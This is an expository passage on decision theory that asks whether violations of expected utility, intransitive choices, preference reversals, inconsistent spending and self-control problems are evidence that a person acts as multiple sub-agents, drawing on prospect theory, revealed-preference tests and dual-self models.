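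The same two functions also produce the Allais pattern with francs. For lotteries with several prizes, the later version of the theory weights the chance of getting at least a given amount. In the lottery with a 15% chance of 23 francs and an 80% chance of 17, the 23 francs get a weight of 0.215. The 95% chance of at least 17 has a weight of 0.856, which leaves 0.641 for the 17 francs. The lottery's total weighted value is about 8.8, compared with 9.6 for a certain 17 francs, so she takes the certain amount. But a 20% chance of 17 francs has a total of about 2.5, and a 15% chance of 23 has about 2.6, so she switches to the riskier option.

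None of this requires sub-agents, because the person's value function and weighting function stay the same throughout.

We could instead say that a cautious self takes charge when a prize is certain and a bold self takes charge otherwise. This fits the same two choices but makes a different prediction for chances in between. The person in our table still prefers a 95% chance of 16 francs to a 76% chance of 21 (7.9 to 7.3), and switches only when the chances are lower, such as 75% and 60%. A bold self that took charge whenever no prize was certain would choose the 76% chance. Control could pass gradually between the selves, but this account would then need a rule for the handover that does more than copy the weighting function.

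Prospect theory doesn't predict the common ratio effect in every experiment, because a distorted probability rarely changes the choice when one option is much better. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated the choices of a person with γ = σ = 0.8 for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and the effect appeared in only 383. In all of these, the sure amount was within about 20% of the riskier option's average payout. In the franc example, the sure amount is 16 and the riskier option's average payout is 0.8 × 21 = 16.8.

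Prospect theory doesn't describe everyone. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) sorted people into three types by their choices in Allais-type problems, and classed 38% as prospect theory types. These are differences between people, so they don't show that any one person switches between types.

McGranaghan and colleagues' 2026 results are a more serious problem. Across much of the range they tested, people showed some common ratio effect and a reversed Allais pattern, and they liked mixtures of a sure amount with a lottery. Neither prospect theory in its usual forms nor the leading alternatives allow this combination. For example, some people might prefer a lottery with a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35 to either of the options it mixes, which are $27 for sure and a 90% chance of $35.

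Two sub-agents that settle a disagreement by drawing lots might also prefer a mixture. But in McGranaghan and colleagues' model, people like mixtures because they have a single preference that trades off the total chance of winning something against the expected value of the winnings. The researchers developed this model after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

### Do people stand by their violations?

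People may violate independence by mistake, even though they think it is a good rule. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked participants which of several axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with money depending on the answer. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider.

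Many people wanted to follow the axioms and changed their lottery choices to fit them. This weakens the argument that people's persistent violations discredit the axioms, but doesn't refute it, since some people left their choices in conflict with the axioms. Pointing out an inconsistency may also pressure people to remove it, whether or not they care about the axiom.

When a person accepts an axiom but makes a choice that violates it, a reflective part of her may be disagreeing with an impulsive part. Or she may be a single agent who misjudged what the axiom requires in that case and can correct her mistake. If she corrects her choice but reverts as soon as she is no longer shown the conflict, the first explanation would fit better.

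### Similar patterns without risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea 2024) suggests that some violations come from the difficulty of the task. Oprea asked people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. People valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They seemed to weight probabilities and fear losses even with mirrors, which have no probabilities and no possible losses. Those who showed these patterns more strongly with mirrors also tended to show them more strongly with lotteries.

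Risk preferences can't explain why someone would misvalue a guaranteed $2.50. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the complexity of the options rather than from attitudes to risk. This makes sub-agents even less necessary to explain the behaviour, since a single person can make systematic errors in a difficult calculation.

Critics replied that many participants may have misunderstood the mirrors. Three quarters of Oprea's sample made at least one error in the training questions. When the critics dropped these people and looked at the median valuation, the prospect theory pattern in the mirrors seemed to disappear. The research blog Data Colada added that Oprea's paper doesn't explain exactly how complexity would lead to the same predictions as prospect theory.

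Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the pattern remains in the mean of the smaller sample, and that the median is a poor summary of these data. But the mean can show the pattern even if most people value mirrors correctly, as long as a minority misvalues them badly. The smaller sample therefore doesn't establish that the typical person who understood the task made these errors.

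In a shorter reply to Data Colada, Oprea denied that his paper rejects prospect theory as a description of behaviour. The dispute is about whether a person's decision weights reflect what she wants or how she misjudges complicated options. If they reflect misjudgment, the pattern in her choices should weaken when someone presents the options more simply.

### How close does expected utility come?

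A person can violate independence and still behave much like an expected utility maximiser. Chambers and Echenique (2026) make this idea precise in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*. We measure a lottery as we measured the trip to Bangkok, by finding the chance of the best prize (with the worst prize otherwise) that the person likes exactly as much. Under expected utility theory, mixing two lotteries averages these chances. If one lottery is as good as an 80% chance of the best prize and another is as good as a 40% chance, an even mixture of the two should be as good as a 60% chance.

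Suppose a person's answers always fall within ε of the average, and her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Suppose also that one sure prize is best and another is worst, and that she always prefers a higher chance of the best to a lower one. Then some function U describes her actual preferences, and some expected utility function V is close to U. Both run from 0 to 1 and give every sure prize the same value. For a lottery with k ≥ 2 possible prizes, they differ by less than (k − 1)ε. If ε is 0.05, the gap is below 0.05 for a lottery with two prizes and below 0.10 for one with three.

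A second theorem starts from independence. Suppose a person is indifferent between two lotteries, and the experimenter mixes each with the same third lottery. She may then prefer one mixture to the other, but changing one of the mixing proportions by less than ε always makes her indifferent again. Under this condition, the gap is less than n²ε, where n is the number of prizes in the whole set. This guarantee is weaker, since the bound is already 9ε with only three prizes.

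If we raise the 25% chance of 16 francs to 29%, the person in our table takes the safer option in both choices, so the common ratio effect disappears. But this one small adjustment doesn't prove that ε is small, because both theorems require the axiom to hold approximately for every lottery. An experimenter would have to measure violations across the whole range of lotteries, and McGranaghan and colleagues found that even the direction of the violations can change.

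Chambers and Echenique also compared expected utility with a version of prospect theory that other researchers had fitted to data. For lotteries between the best and worst prizes, the two differed by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. How much this gap matters depends on what we want to predict. If we use the value function in our table but leave probabilities undistorted, we wrongly predict that the person will take the 25% chance of 16 francs. She values that choice only 0.23 less than the one she would actually make, on a scale where 21 francs for sure is worth 11.42. The error is larger when we predict the sure amount she would accept instead of an 80% chance of 21 francs. Expected utility gives 15.9 francs, but she would accept 12.9.

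## Circular choices and consistency in spending

A person who violates independence may still rank all her options in one stable order. Circular choices would be a more serious problem for a utility function, because no assignment of numbers can fit them. May's students made circular choices between marriage partners, but each student answered each question only once. Later researchers asked the same people the same questions many times, to separate circular preferences from random variation in their choices.

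### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce circular preferences.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so these people would choose e for its better chance. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

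Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. He counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had circular preferences, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

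Tversky wanted to know whether anyone could reliably have circular preferences. Because he selected his participants, six out of eight is not an estimate of how common such preferences are. He also gave a single session to 36 new students. Thirteen met his screening criterion with these gambles, but only six did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

One participant explained afterwards that he chose the higher payoff when two gambles were similar and the higher probability when they were very different. He wasn't sure whether this rule could lead to circular choices. He was one person following one rule, much like the job-seeker who ignored small differences in pay. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

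### Preferences that change from day to day

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that Tversky's standard can classify preferences as circular when they aren't. They describe a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She explains that she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent on each day, but her majority choices across the three days form a circle, which is Condorcet's pattern with days in place of voters.

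Choices that come from changing but transitive rankings still have to obey a limit. Suppose someone chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. She must then rank x above y and y above z at least 80% of the time, and whenever she does, she also ranks x above z. In general,

P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1.

The adviser just meets the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, and she picks the alumni center over the coffee shop a third of the time. The Harvard student with the 15% figure doesn't meet it, because he chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%, so he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time. But with only 20 choices per pair, a shortfall of this size can be due to chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all his choices together, they found no significant departure from the model (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight students departed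 from it significantly. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution, and that by his own majority standard only one of the violations he found was significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 data sets from other studies and found four significant violations, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. However, these data pool many people's answers, which weakens the evidence. If half the people had circular preferences in one direction and half in the other, the circles would cancel out.

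Their own experiment avoids this problem. Eighteen unscreened students at the University of Illinois chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles, one of which was Tversky's with updated prizes. Only one student violated the limit significantly, in two of the three sets. In simulations, the test caught 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that break the limit. That rate is an average, so the test could easily miss someone who breaks the limit only slightly.

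These results support transitivity, but they don't show that a person has one utility function. The model allows all 120 strict rankings of five gambles, each with any probability. The adviser's single goal is to walk less, and her ranking changes with her location. Someone else's ranking might change because different sub-agents take charge on different days, yet both people could have the same choice frequencies.

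### Evidence from response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) looked for circles by applying the response-time method from the Zurich lottery experiment to two older experiments on transitivity. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries. In the other, 30 people each made 200 choices in a brain scanner.

The method can detect a circle only if it identifies a preference for every pair in the loop. It did so for 21% of the possible loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. On average, 19.24% of each person's identified loops were circular in the first experiment and 13.83% in the second. Individual shares ranged from about 2% to 40% in the first and from zero to 50% in the second.

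One participant's majority choices in the scanner were circular. He or she chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60%. The response times supported all three preferences. Another participant's majority choices were also circular, but the researchers did not count that circle because the response times supported only two of the three preferences.

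Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the circles they count, even if the preferences vary. This conclusion depends on the data being accurate enough. In the scanner experiment, 60% of 20 choices is 12 against 8, and the researchers applied the method directly to the observed choices and decision times, so luck may have produced some of the circles. The method also assumes that a given strength of preference always goes with the same decision speed. If a person had one sub-agent that decided quickly and another slowly, a quick choice would no longer indicate a strong preference.

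Other recent estimates are lower. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, had 220 people judge each problem four times, used the repetitions to separate random errors from real preferences, and found a rate of transitivity violations of about 3%. Reviews of attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment also disagree. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that the circular pattern did not reappear, while Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, find that many individuals in six replications broke the majority standard in predictable ways. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of standard, since the adviser would fail the majority standard but pass the one that Regenwetter and colleagues prefer.

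*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) did find violations with the stricter test, in experiments that used a single display for each choice. People's choices were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to combine each option's features before comparing the options. This suggests that circular choices come from comparing options one feature at a time. Changing the display doesn't obviously change anyone's goals, so one chooser using a shortcut explains the result more easily than sub-agents who want different things.

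### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, published by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971, describes another inconsistency. Suppose a man can have a 90% chance of $10 or a 15% chance of $60. Both pay $9 on average, and he chooses the first. But when asked the lowest price he would sell each gamble for, he says $8.50 for the first and $12 for the second, so he puts a higher price on the gamble he rejected. In one of the paper's experiments, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the riskier gamble of a pair every time they had chosen the safer one.

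In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the reversals away. One explanation they tested was that people were careless because too little money was at stake, but the reversals persisted with real payments.

*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) explains that the pattern implies either circular preferences or answers that depend on the procedure. If the man's prices are accurate, his preferences are circular, because he likes the risky gamble as much as $12, prefers $12 to $8.50, likes $8.50 as much as the safe gamble, and prefers the safe gamble to the risky one. But he may have priced the risky gamble too high, perhaps because a question about dollars draws attention to the $60.

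We can tell these apart by offering him $10 for certain, an amount between his two prices. If his preferences are circular, he should choose the risky gamble over $10 and $10 over the safe gamble. If he overpriced the risky gamble, he should choose $10 over it. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman ran a test of this kind in 1990 and found that only about a tenth of the reversals were circular. Most of the rest came from overpricing the risky gamble.

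The man may well have a stable ranking when he chooses between gambles, but the prices he puts on them imply a different ranking. A utility function that fits his choices will therefore predict his prices badly. We don't need to suppose that one sub-agent chooses and another sets prices, because a person with one set of goals can still misjudge what a gamble is worth.

### When a useless option changes the choice

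A fixed ranking also implies that adding an option nobody wants should not change what a person chooses. Suppose a woman is choosing between flat A, at £900 a month and 20 minutes from work, and flat B, at £1,100 and 10 minutes away. A letting agent then shows her flat C, at £950 and 25 minutes away. C is worse than A in both rent and travel time, but cheaper than B. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982 that adding an option like C makes more people choose A, which researchers call the attraction effect.

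If she picks B from the first two flats but A from all three, she violates contraction consistency, and no single ranking fits her choices. Any ranking that puts A first among three flats also puts it first among two, so if rankings vary in the same way whatever is on offer, adding C can lower A's share of choices but never raise it. The attraction effect therefore counts against the model that accounted for most of Tversky's data, unless the menu influences the ranking.

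The menu can have this effect even if she has no sub-agents. Seeing flat C may convince her that A is good value, or give her an easy reason to pick it. The effect may also matter less outside the laboratory. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when they described options with numbers, but it largely disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or tasted them.

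### A test for spending

Economists can test for a stable ranking by looking at what a person buys as prices change, without asking her to choose between pairs. Suppose a shopper buys two goods. At prices (2, 1), she buys four units of the first and two of the second, written (4, 2). At prices (1, 2), she buys (2, 4).

| | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (2, 1) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
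| At prices (1, 2) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

On the first occasion she could have bought (2, 4) and had 2 left to spend on more of either good. If she always prefers more to less, she must like (4, 2) better than (2, 4). On the second occasion the same reasoning gives the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits both purchases.

The circle can be longer when there are more purchases. We say that a purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any other that cost no more, and a strict preference over any that cost less. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle A to bundle B, no purchase may reveal a strict preference for B over A.

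In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this axiom is all that utility maximisation requires of a finite set of purchases. Write pₖ for the prices and xₖ for the bundle on occasion k, and p·x for the cost of x at prices p. Afriat's theorem states that these conditions are equivalent:

- Some utility function fits all the purchases, and the shopper can always become better off through some small change in her bundle.
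- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
- There are numbers Uₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that Uₗ ≤ Uₖ + λₖ pₖ·(xₗ − xₖ) for every pair of occasions k and l.
- A continuous, concave utility function that rises with the amounts fits all the purchases.

Here Uₖ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion k, and λₖ is the extra utility one more unit of money would have given. For our shopper, the third condition requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

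Failing the axiom by a penny is less serious than failing it by half one's income. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious a failure is by shrinking the shopper's budgets. A purchase counts as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. The index is the highest e at which the circle disappears (strictly, the limit of such values). In our example the shopper spent 10 when the alternative cost 8. Both strict preferences remain at any e above 0.8 and disappear at 0.8, so her index is 0.8. She behaves like someone who may waste up to 20% of her budget.

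Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from her. The trader buys (4, 2) for 8 when prices are (1, 2) and sells it to her for 10 when they are (2, 1), then buys (2, 4) for 8 at prices (2, 1) and sells it to her for 10 at (1, 2). The total profit is 4 on spending of 20, again 20%. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends this kind of measure as a way to gauge how far a consumer is from maximising utility. The two measures can disagree because the efficiency index depends only on the step in a circle where she could have saved the smallest share of her spending. If (4, 2) had cost 9.9 instead of 8 on the second occasion, the index would be 0.99, but the trader could still extract 10.5% of her spending. Dembo argues in a job-market paper that three common indices, including Afriat's, also lack basic statistical properties that a measure of error should have.

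### How random shoppers pass

A high score is impressive only if a shopper choosing at random would have scored lower. Suppose such a shopper spends 10 at each of the two sets of prices, picking a random point on each budget line. The first purchase is affordable at the second prices only if it contains more than 3⅓ units of the first good, which is true of a third of the line. The second purchase is affordable at the first prices with the same probability. The shopper breaks the axiom only if both happen, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so eight in nine such shoppers would get a perfect score.

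If prices had stayed the same while income doubled, the budget lines would never have crossed, and nobody who spent the whole budget could have failed the consistency test. Records of real spending often have this problem, because incomes can change a great deal while relative prices change very little.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, avoided this problem by setting the budgets themselves. They ran an online experiment with a panel of Dutch households, 1,182 of them according to the blog post *Who is rational?* (2011). In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a budget line at random, and the participant divided tokens between a blue and a red account, one of which would pay out. Twenty-five lines make 300 pairs, many of which cross, so random choices would be very unlikely to pass a consistency test. The average efficiency index was about 0.88, so the typical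 participant was far from random but not perfectly consistent.

Participants whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. The association changed little when Choi and colleagues controlled for current and past income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and personality. Consistency in the experiment therefore seems to reflect something that matters outside it, though the study doesn't show that consistency makes people richer.

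A person can get a perfect score on even a demanding test by following a poor rule. Someone who puts every token in the blue account passes, because the test checks only whether some ranking fits her choices, and a ranking by number of blue tokens fits them. If both accounts are equally likely to pay, this is a bad rule whenever red tokens are cheaper.

### Supermarket receipts

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) examines the food purchases of 494 households at four shops in a Midwestern American city over two years. Eighty percent of the households (396) violated the axiom at least once. But a trader could typically have extracted only about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 in an average month.

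Some of the violations may not be real. Shops' listed prices can differ from what customers pay, and grouping many products into one category can create circles that weren't in the original purchases. Echenique and colleagues found that errors in the recorded prices could account for the violations, so they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent. But their test rejects that hypothesis less often than it should. Whether 6% is small also depends on how much a shopper choosing at random would lose at the same prices.

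Poorer, older and less educated households had more severe violations. So did smaller households, which we would not expect if the violations came mainly from family members having different preferences.

### Mistakes or two shoppers

We can't tell from a low score why a person is inconsistent. Our shopper with an index of 0.8 may want equal amounts of the two goods, which would be 3⅓ units of each on both occasions. In that case she misjudged, and bought too much of the first good one day and too much of the second the other day. Or she may have two sub-agents who take turns. One always wants two units of the first good for every unit of the second, so it buys (4, 2) at the first prices. The other wants the reverse, so it buys (2, 4) at the second prices. Both explanations lead to the same purchases, and therefore to the same score.

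A new budget could distinguish these two explanations. If both prices are 1 and she has 9 to spend, a person who makes mistakes should buy bundles scattered around (4.5, 4.5). Two sub-agents should buy (6, 3) on some days and (3, 6) on others, with little in between. An experimenter would have to offer this budget many times, because a single purchase of (6, 3) could still be a mistake.

If a shopper's purchases fell into two clusters, that would support describing her as more than one agent, but she might just cook different meals on different days. In supermarket data, the two clusters might even come from two people who live together.

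## Self-control and choices over time

People often plan to save, diet or stop smoking, then do the opposite, and they sometimes pay to prevent this. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) gives the example of Christmas clubs, savings schemes that were popular even though they paid no interest for many years. Some smokers buy cigarettes by the packet, although cartons are much cheaper, to avoid having many in the house. In standard consumer theory, nobody can gain by giving up options, because a person can ignore the ones she doesn't want. Writers therefore cite paying to limit one's own choices more often than any other evidence for divided selves.

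### Discounting and present bias

Economists usually assume that people discount exponentially, which means that each day of delay multiplies the utility of a reward by the same factor δ, between 0 and 1:

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

where cₜ is what the person consumes t days from now. Postponing two rewards by the same number of days multiplies both utilities by the same amount, so it never changes which one she prefers. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people who discount the future in any other way will want to revise their plans as time passes.

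Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a second factor, β, which is below 1 and applies equally to everything that isn't immediate:

U = u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …]

Suppose that a woman has β = 0.7 and δ = 1, and that her utility equals the amount of money she gets. She values 120 tomorrow at 0.7 × 120 = 84, so she would rather have 100 now. But she values 100 in 30 days at 70 and 120 in 31 days at 84, so she prefers to wait for the 120. When the thirtieth day arrives, the 100 is immediate and she takes it instead. If she foresees this present bias, she may want to commit herself in advance, but a naive person, who expects to keep to her plan, sees no need to.

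At any moment this woman has a single ranking of all her options, and the formula that produces it never changes. But she ranks the same two payments differently on day 0 and day 30, so economists often model her as a series of selves, one for each day, who play a game against one another.

A change of preference doesn't by itself give her a reason to commit. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner but at dinner time wants meat. If he shops at three and knows his taste will change, he should buy fish only if he regards the earlier preference as the right one. By contrast, a man who always orders too much in restaurants, because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, has good reason to phone in his order at three. We can't tell from the discount function alone which of these men a saver or a dieter resembles.

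### Selves who take turns

In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) described smokers and dieters as behaving like two people in a contest for control. In a smoker's case, one wants clean lungs and the other adores tobacco.

Schelling's 1982 lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguish this contest from ordinary changes of mood. Two hotel guests might both know that they will want to watch the late film on television. One makes sure his room has a television, while the other would pay extra to have it disconnected. The first guest's wants change during the day, but he treats tonight's wishes as his own and manages them all, as a parent divides things among children. Schelling thinks the second guest has no such manager, only selves that are each in command part of the time and care about what happens while the other is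 in command.

Schelling's selves can be brought out by drink, anger, drowsiness or panic, whereas the daily selves of quasi-hyperbolic discounting conflict because a reward is near. Schelling's selves can also work against each other in both directions. A present-biased person takes what she can today but always wants her future selves to be patient, while Schelling's wayward self may do something irreversible that the sober self must live with, such as giving away all his money or joining the foreign legion. Schelling also admitted to a bias in how we judge these contests, since he wrote only when he was awake and so could not represent the self that would rather stay in bed.

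Schelling meant this more literally in some works than in others. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) he suggested, citing hypnosis and amnesia among other things, that a human brain should be able to represent more than one "person". In the lectures he claimed only that people act as if two selves alternated, and preferred not to take a position on whether they really do.

### A planner and many doers

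Shefrin and Thaler's model of a person restores the manager, as a single planner alongside one doer for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that period. Suppose a man earns 100 a month for three months and can borrow without interest. Left alone, the first doer would borrow 200 and spend 300, leaving nothing for the other two. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all three doers but can't spend money directly.

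The planner can restrain a doer by imposing a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or by making the doer want less, for example through guilt. Guilt lowers the doer's enjoyment of everything it consumes, so the planner adds guilt only until the loss to the present doer outweighs the gain to later doers. A strict external rule avoids this loss but is inflexible and often expensive to enforce.

A bank owner who hires a loan officer faces the same choice. The officer may be as good as the owner at judging applicants but doesn't keep the profits, so the owner replaces some of the officer's judgement with a scoring formula. Shefrin and Thaler argue that if people are like organisations, they should use the same devices, and they do. For example, some college basketball players who had signed professional contracts asked for a clause paying them $10,000 as soon as they graduated, which gave them an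 earlier reward for studying.

The model also predicts that people will follow rules that cost them money. Shefrin and Thaler observed that many students turned down subsidised loans at 3% interest, although they could have made a sure gain by putting the money in a savings account. Other people borrowed against their savings at a higher rate than the savings earned, rather than withdraw them. A present-biased consumer without such rules would have taken the cheap loan. But a single agent who knows that she spends whatever is in her account has the same reason to refuse it, so the rule is evidence of a self-control problem and only weak evidence of a separate planner.

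### Bargaining with tomorrow

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains self-control without a planner. In experiments on animals and people, the value of a reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to its delay, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) lists three consequences that experimenters have found. People switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the earlier one gets close, they commit themselves in advance to prevent this, and they are less impulsive when they choose for a whole series of occasions at once.

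An example shows how the last of these works. Suppose that a reward of size A after D days is worth A/(1 + D), and that every Monday a man can have 6 at once or 11 the next day. On the first Monday the larger reward is worth 11/2 = 5.5, so he takes the 6. Now suppose he decides for three Mondays together. The smaller rewards are worth 6 + 6/8 + 6/15 = 7.15, and the larger ones 11/2 + 11/9 + 11/16 = 7.41, so he chooses to wait all three times. Under exponential discounting, grouping the choices never changes the decision, because the two rewards on each later Monday are scaled down by the same factor.

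Nothing forces him to keep to the decision when the second Monday comes. Ainslie explains why he might keep to it anyway with what he calls a private side bet. One doughnut makes no difference to anyone's weight, but a dieter may believe that if he eats this one he will go on eating them. He then stands to lose the whole diet. His successive selves are in a kind of limited warfare, and each cooperates only as long as it expects the later ones to do so too. A single lapse should therefore do damage far out of proportion to its size, because it destroys that expectation. In Shefrin and Thaler's model, a doer doesn't care what a lapse implies about later doers, so a lapse matters only if it changes what the planner can do.

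The bet resembles the pizza committee's contract, but instead of being enforced, it holds because of what each self expects the later selves to do. A single agent could behave the same way if she treats today's choice as evidence of what sort of eater she is.

### A long-run self with a costly lever

Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) also describes a conflict between a patient self and impulsive ones, but gives them the same tastes. A new short-run self appears each period and cares only about that period, while the long-run self also cares about the future. In each period, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to use. Using it changes what the short-run self wants but lowers both selves' utility. The short-run self then acts.

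Since each short-run self simply does what it currently likes best, the long-run self can predict it exactly. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the whole game reduces to one person's decision problem, which is to maximise the discounted sum of

u(a) − C(a)

where u(a) is the present utility of action a and C(a) is the cost of getting the short-run self to take it.

The model predicts, unusually, that a person will spend all of a small cash windfall but save most of the same sum if it arrives in a bank account. Moving money between accounts affects only the future, so the short-run self doesn't mind, and the long-run self can limit the person's pocket cash with almost no effort. Unexpected cash goes straight to the short-run self, which spends it all if the sum is small. If the sum is large, self-control is worth the effort, so the person saves part of it.

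The dual-self model also addresses an old problem for expected utility. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if someone maximises the expected utility of wealth and would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one however much they could gain. In the dual-self model, people treat small winnings as pocket money, where each extra dollar quickly becomes less valuable, and spread large winnings over a lifetime.

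The cost of self-control may rise faster than the temptation. Fudenberg and Levine assume this because people find temptation harder to resist when they are also doing a demanding mental task. This assumption can make choices depend on the menu. Suppose broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream give 0, 4 and 6 units of immediate pleasure and are worth 50, 30 and 10 once we include their later effects. Let the cost of self-control be the square of the immediate pleasure given up. If only broccoli and yogurt are available, the person takes broccoli, since 50 − 4² = 34 is more than 30. If ice cream is available too, broccoli gives 50 − 6² = 14, yogurt gives 30 − 2² = 26 and ice cream gives 10, so she takes yogurt. She therefore violates contraction consistency, as the diner does in the frog's legs example.

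Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found that the original model is too sensitive to the timing of decisions, so that adding periods in which nobody does anything changes its predictions. The problem goes away if the short-run self looks a little way ahead. How far ahead it looks is an assumption they changed to repair the predictions, whereas it would be a fact to discover if the selves were real parts of a person. Fudenberg and Levine also write that the theory can equally well describe one self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems, and they cite brain imaging of immediate and delayed rewards in support of such subsystems.

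### How consistent members make an inconsistent group

The models of multiple selves so far contain at least one short-sighted self. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, show that present bias can also arise when every member of a group discounts exponentially, as long as some are more patient than others and the group adds up their utilities.

Take two members with equal weight, one with a discount factor of 0.9 per day and the other with 0.5:

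| Days of delay | Patient member | Impatient member | Average | Factor for the latest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The last column shows the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one more day of waiting. It starts at 0.70 and rises towards 0.9 because the impatient member values distant rewards so little that the patient member increasingly determines the result.

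The pair prefers 10 now to 14 tomorrow, because the 14 is worth 0.70 × 14 = 9.8 today. But it prefers 14 the day after tomorrow to 10 tomorrow, because 0.53 × 14 = 7.42 and 0.70 × 10 = 7. If the members add up their utilities afresh tomorrow, again with equal weights, they will switch to the 10. Throughout, the patient member prefers the 14 while the impatient member prefers the 10.

If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average weight on a reward t days away is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, the rule we used for the man with the Monday rewards.

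The weighted sum of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with expected utility, but a weighted sum of the utilities of exponential discounters with different discount rates does not itself discount exponentially. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if a group's members differ in patience, every method of combining their preferences that respects unanimity and isn't dictatorial must be inconsistent over time. Voting also leads to circular preferences.

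In their laboratory experiment, participants acted as planners and chose payments for other people who had different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. This confirms that people who try to be fair to both patient and impatient members of a group will make inconsistent plans. The experiment doesn't show that anyone's own present bias arises this way.

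One agent with one set of goals can produce the same column of numbers. Suppose a woman doesn't discount the future at all but fears that a promised reward may vanish. She thinks its chance of surviving is either 90% every day or 50% every day, and that the two are equally likely. For her, the reward then has a 0.70 chance of surviving one day and a 0.53 chance of surviving two, as in the table. Jackson and Yariv mention earlier work by Peter Sozou that derives hyperbolic discounting from this kind of uncertainty.

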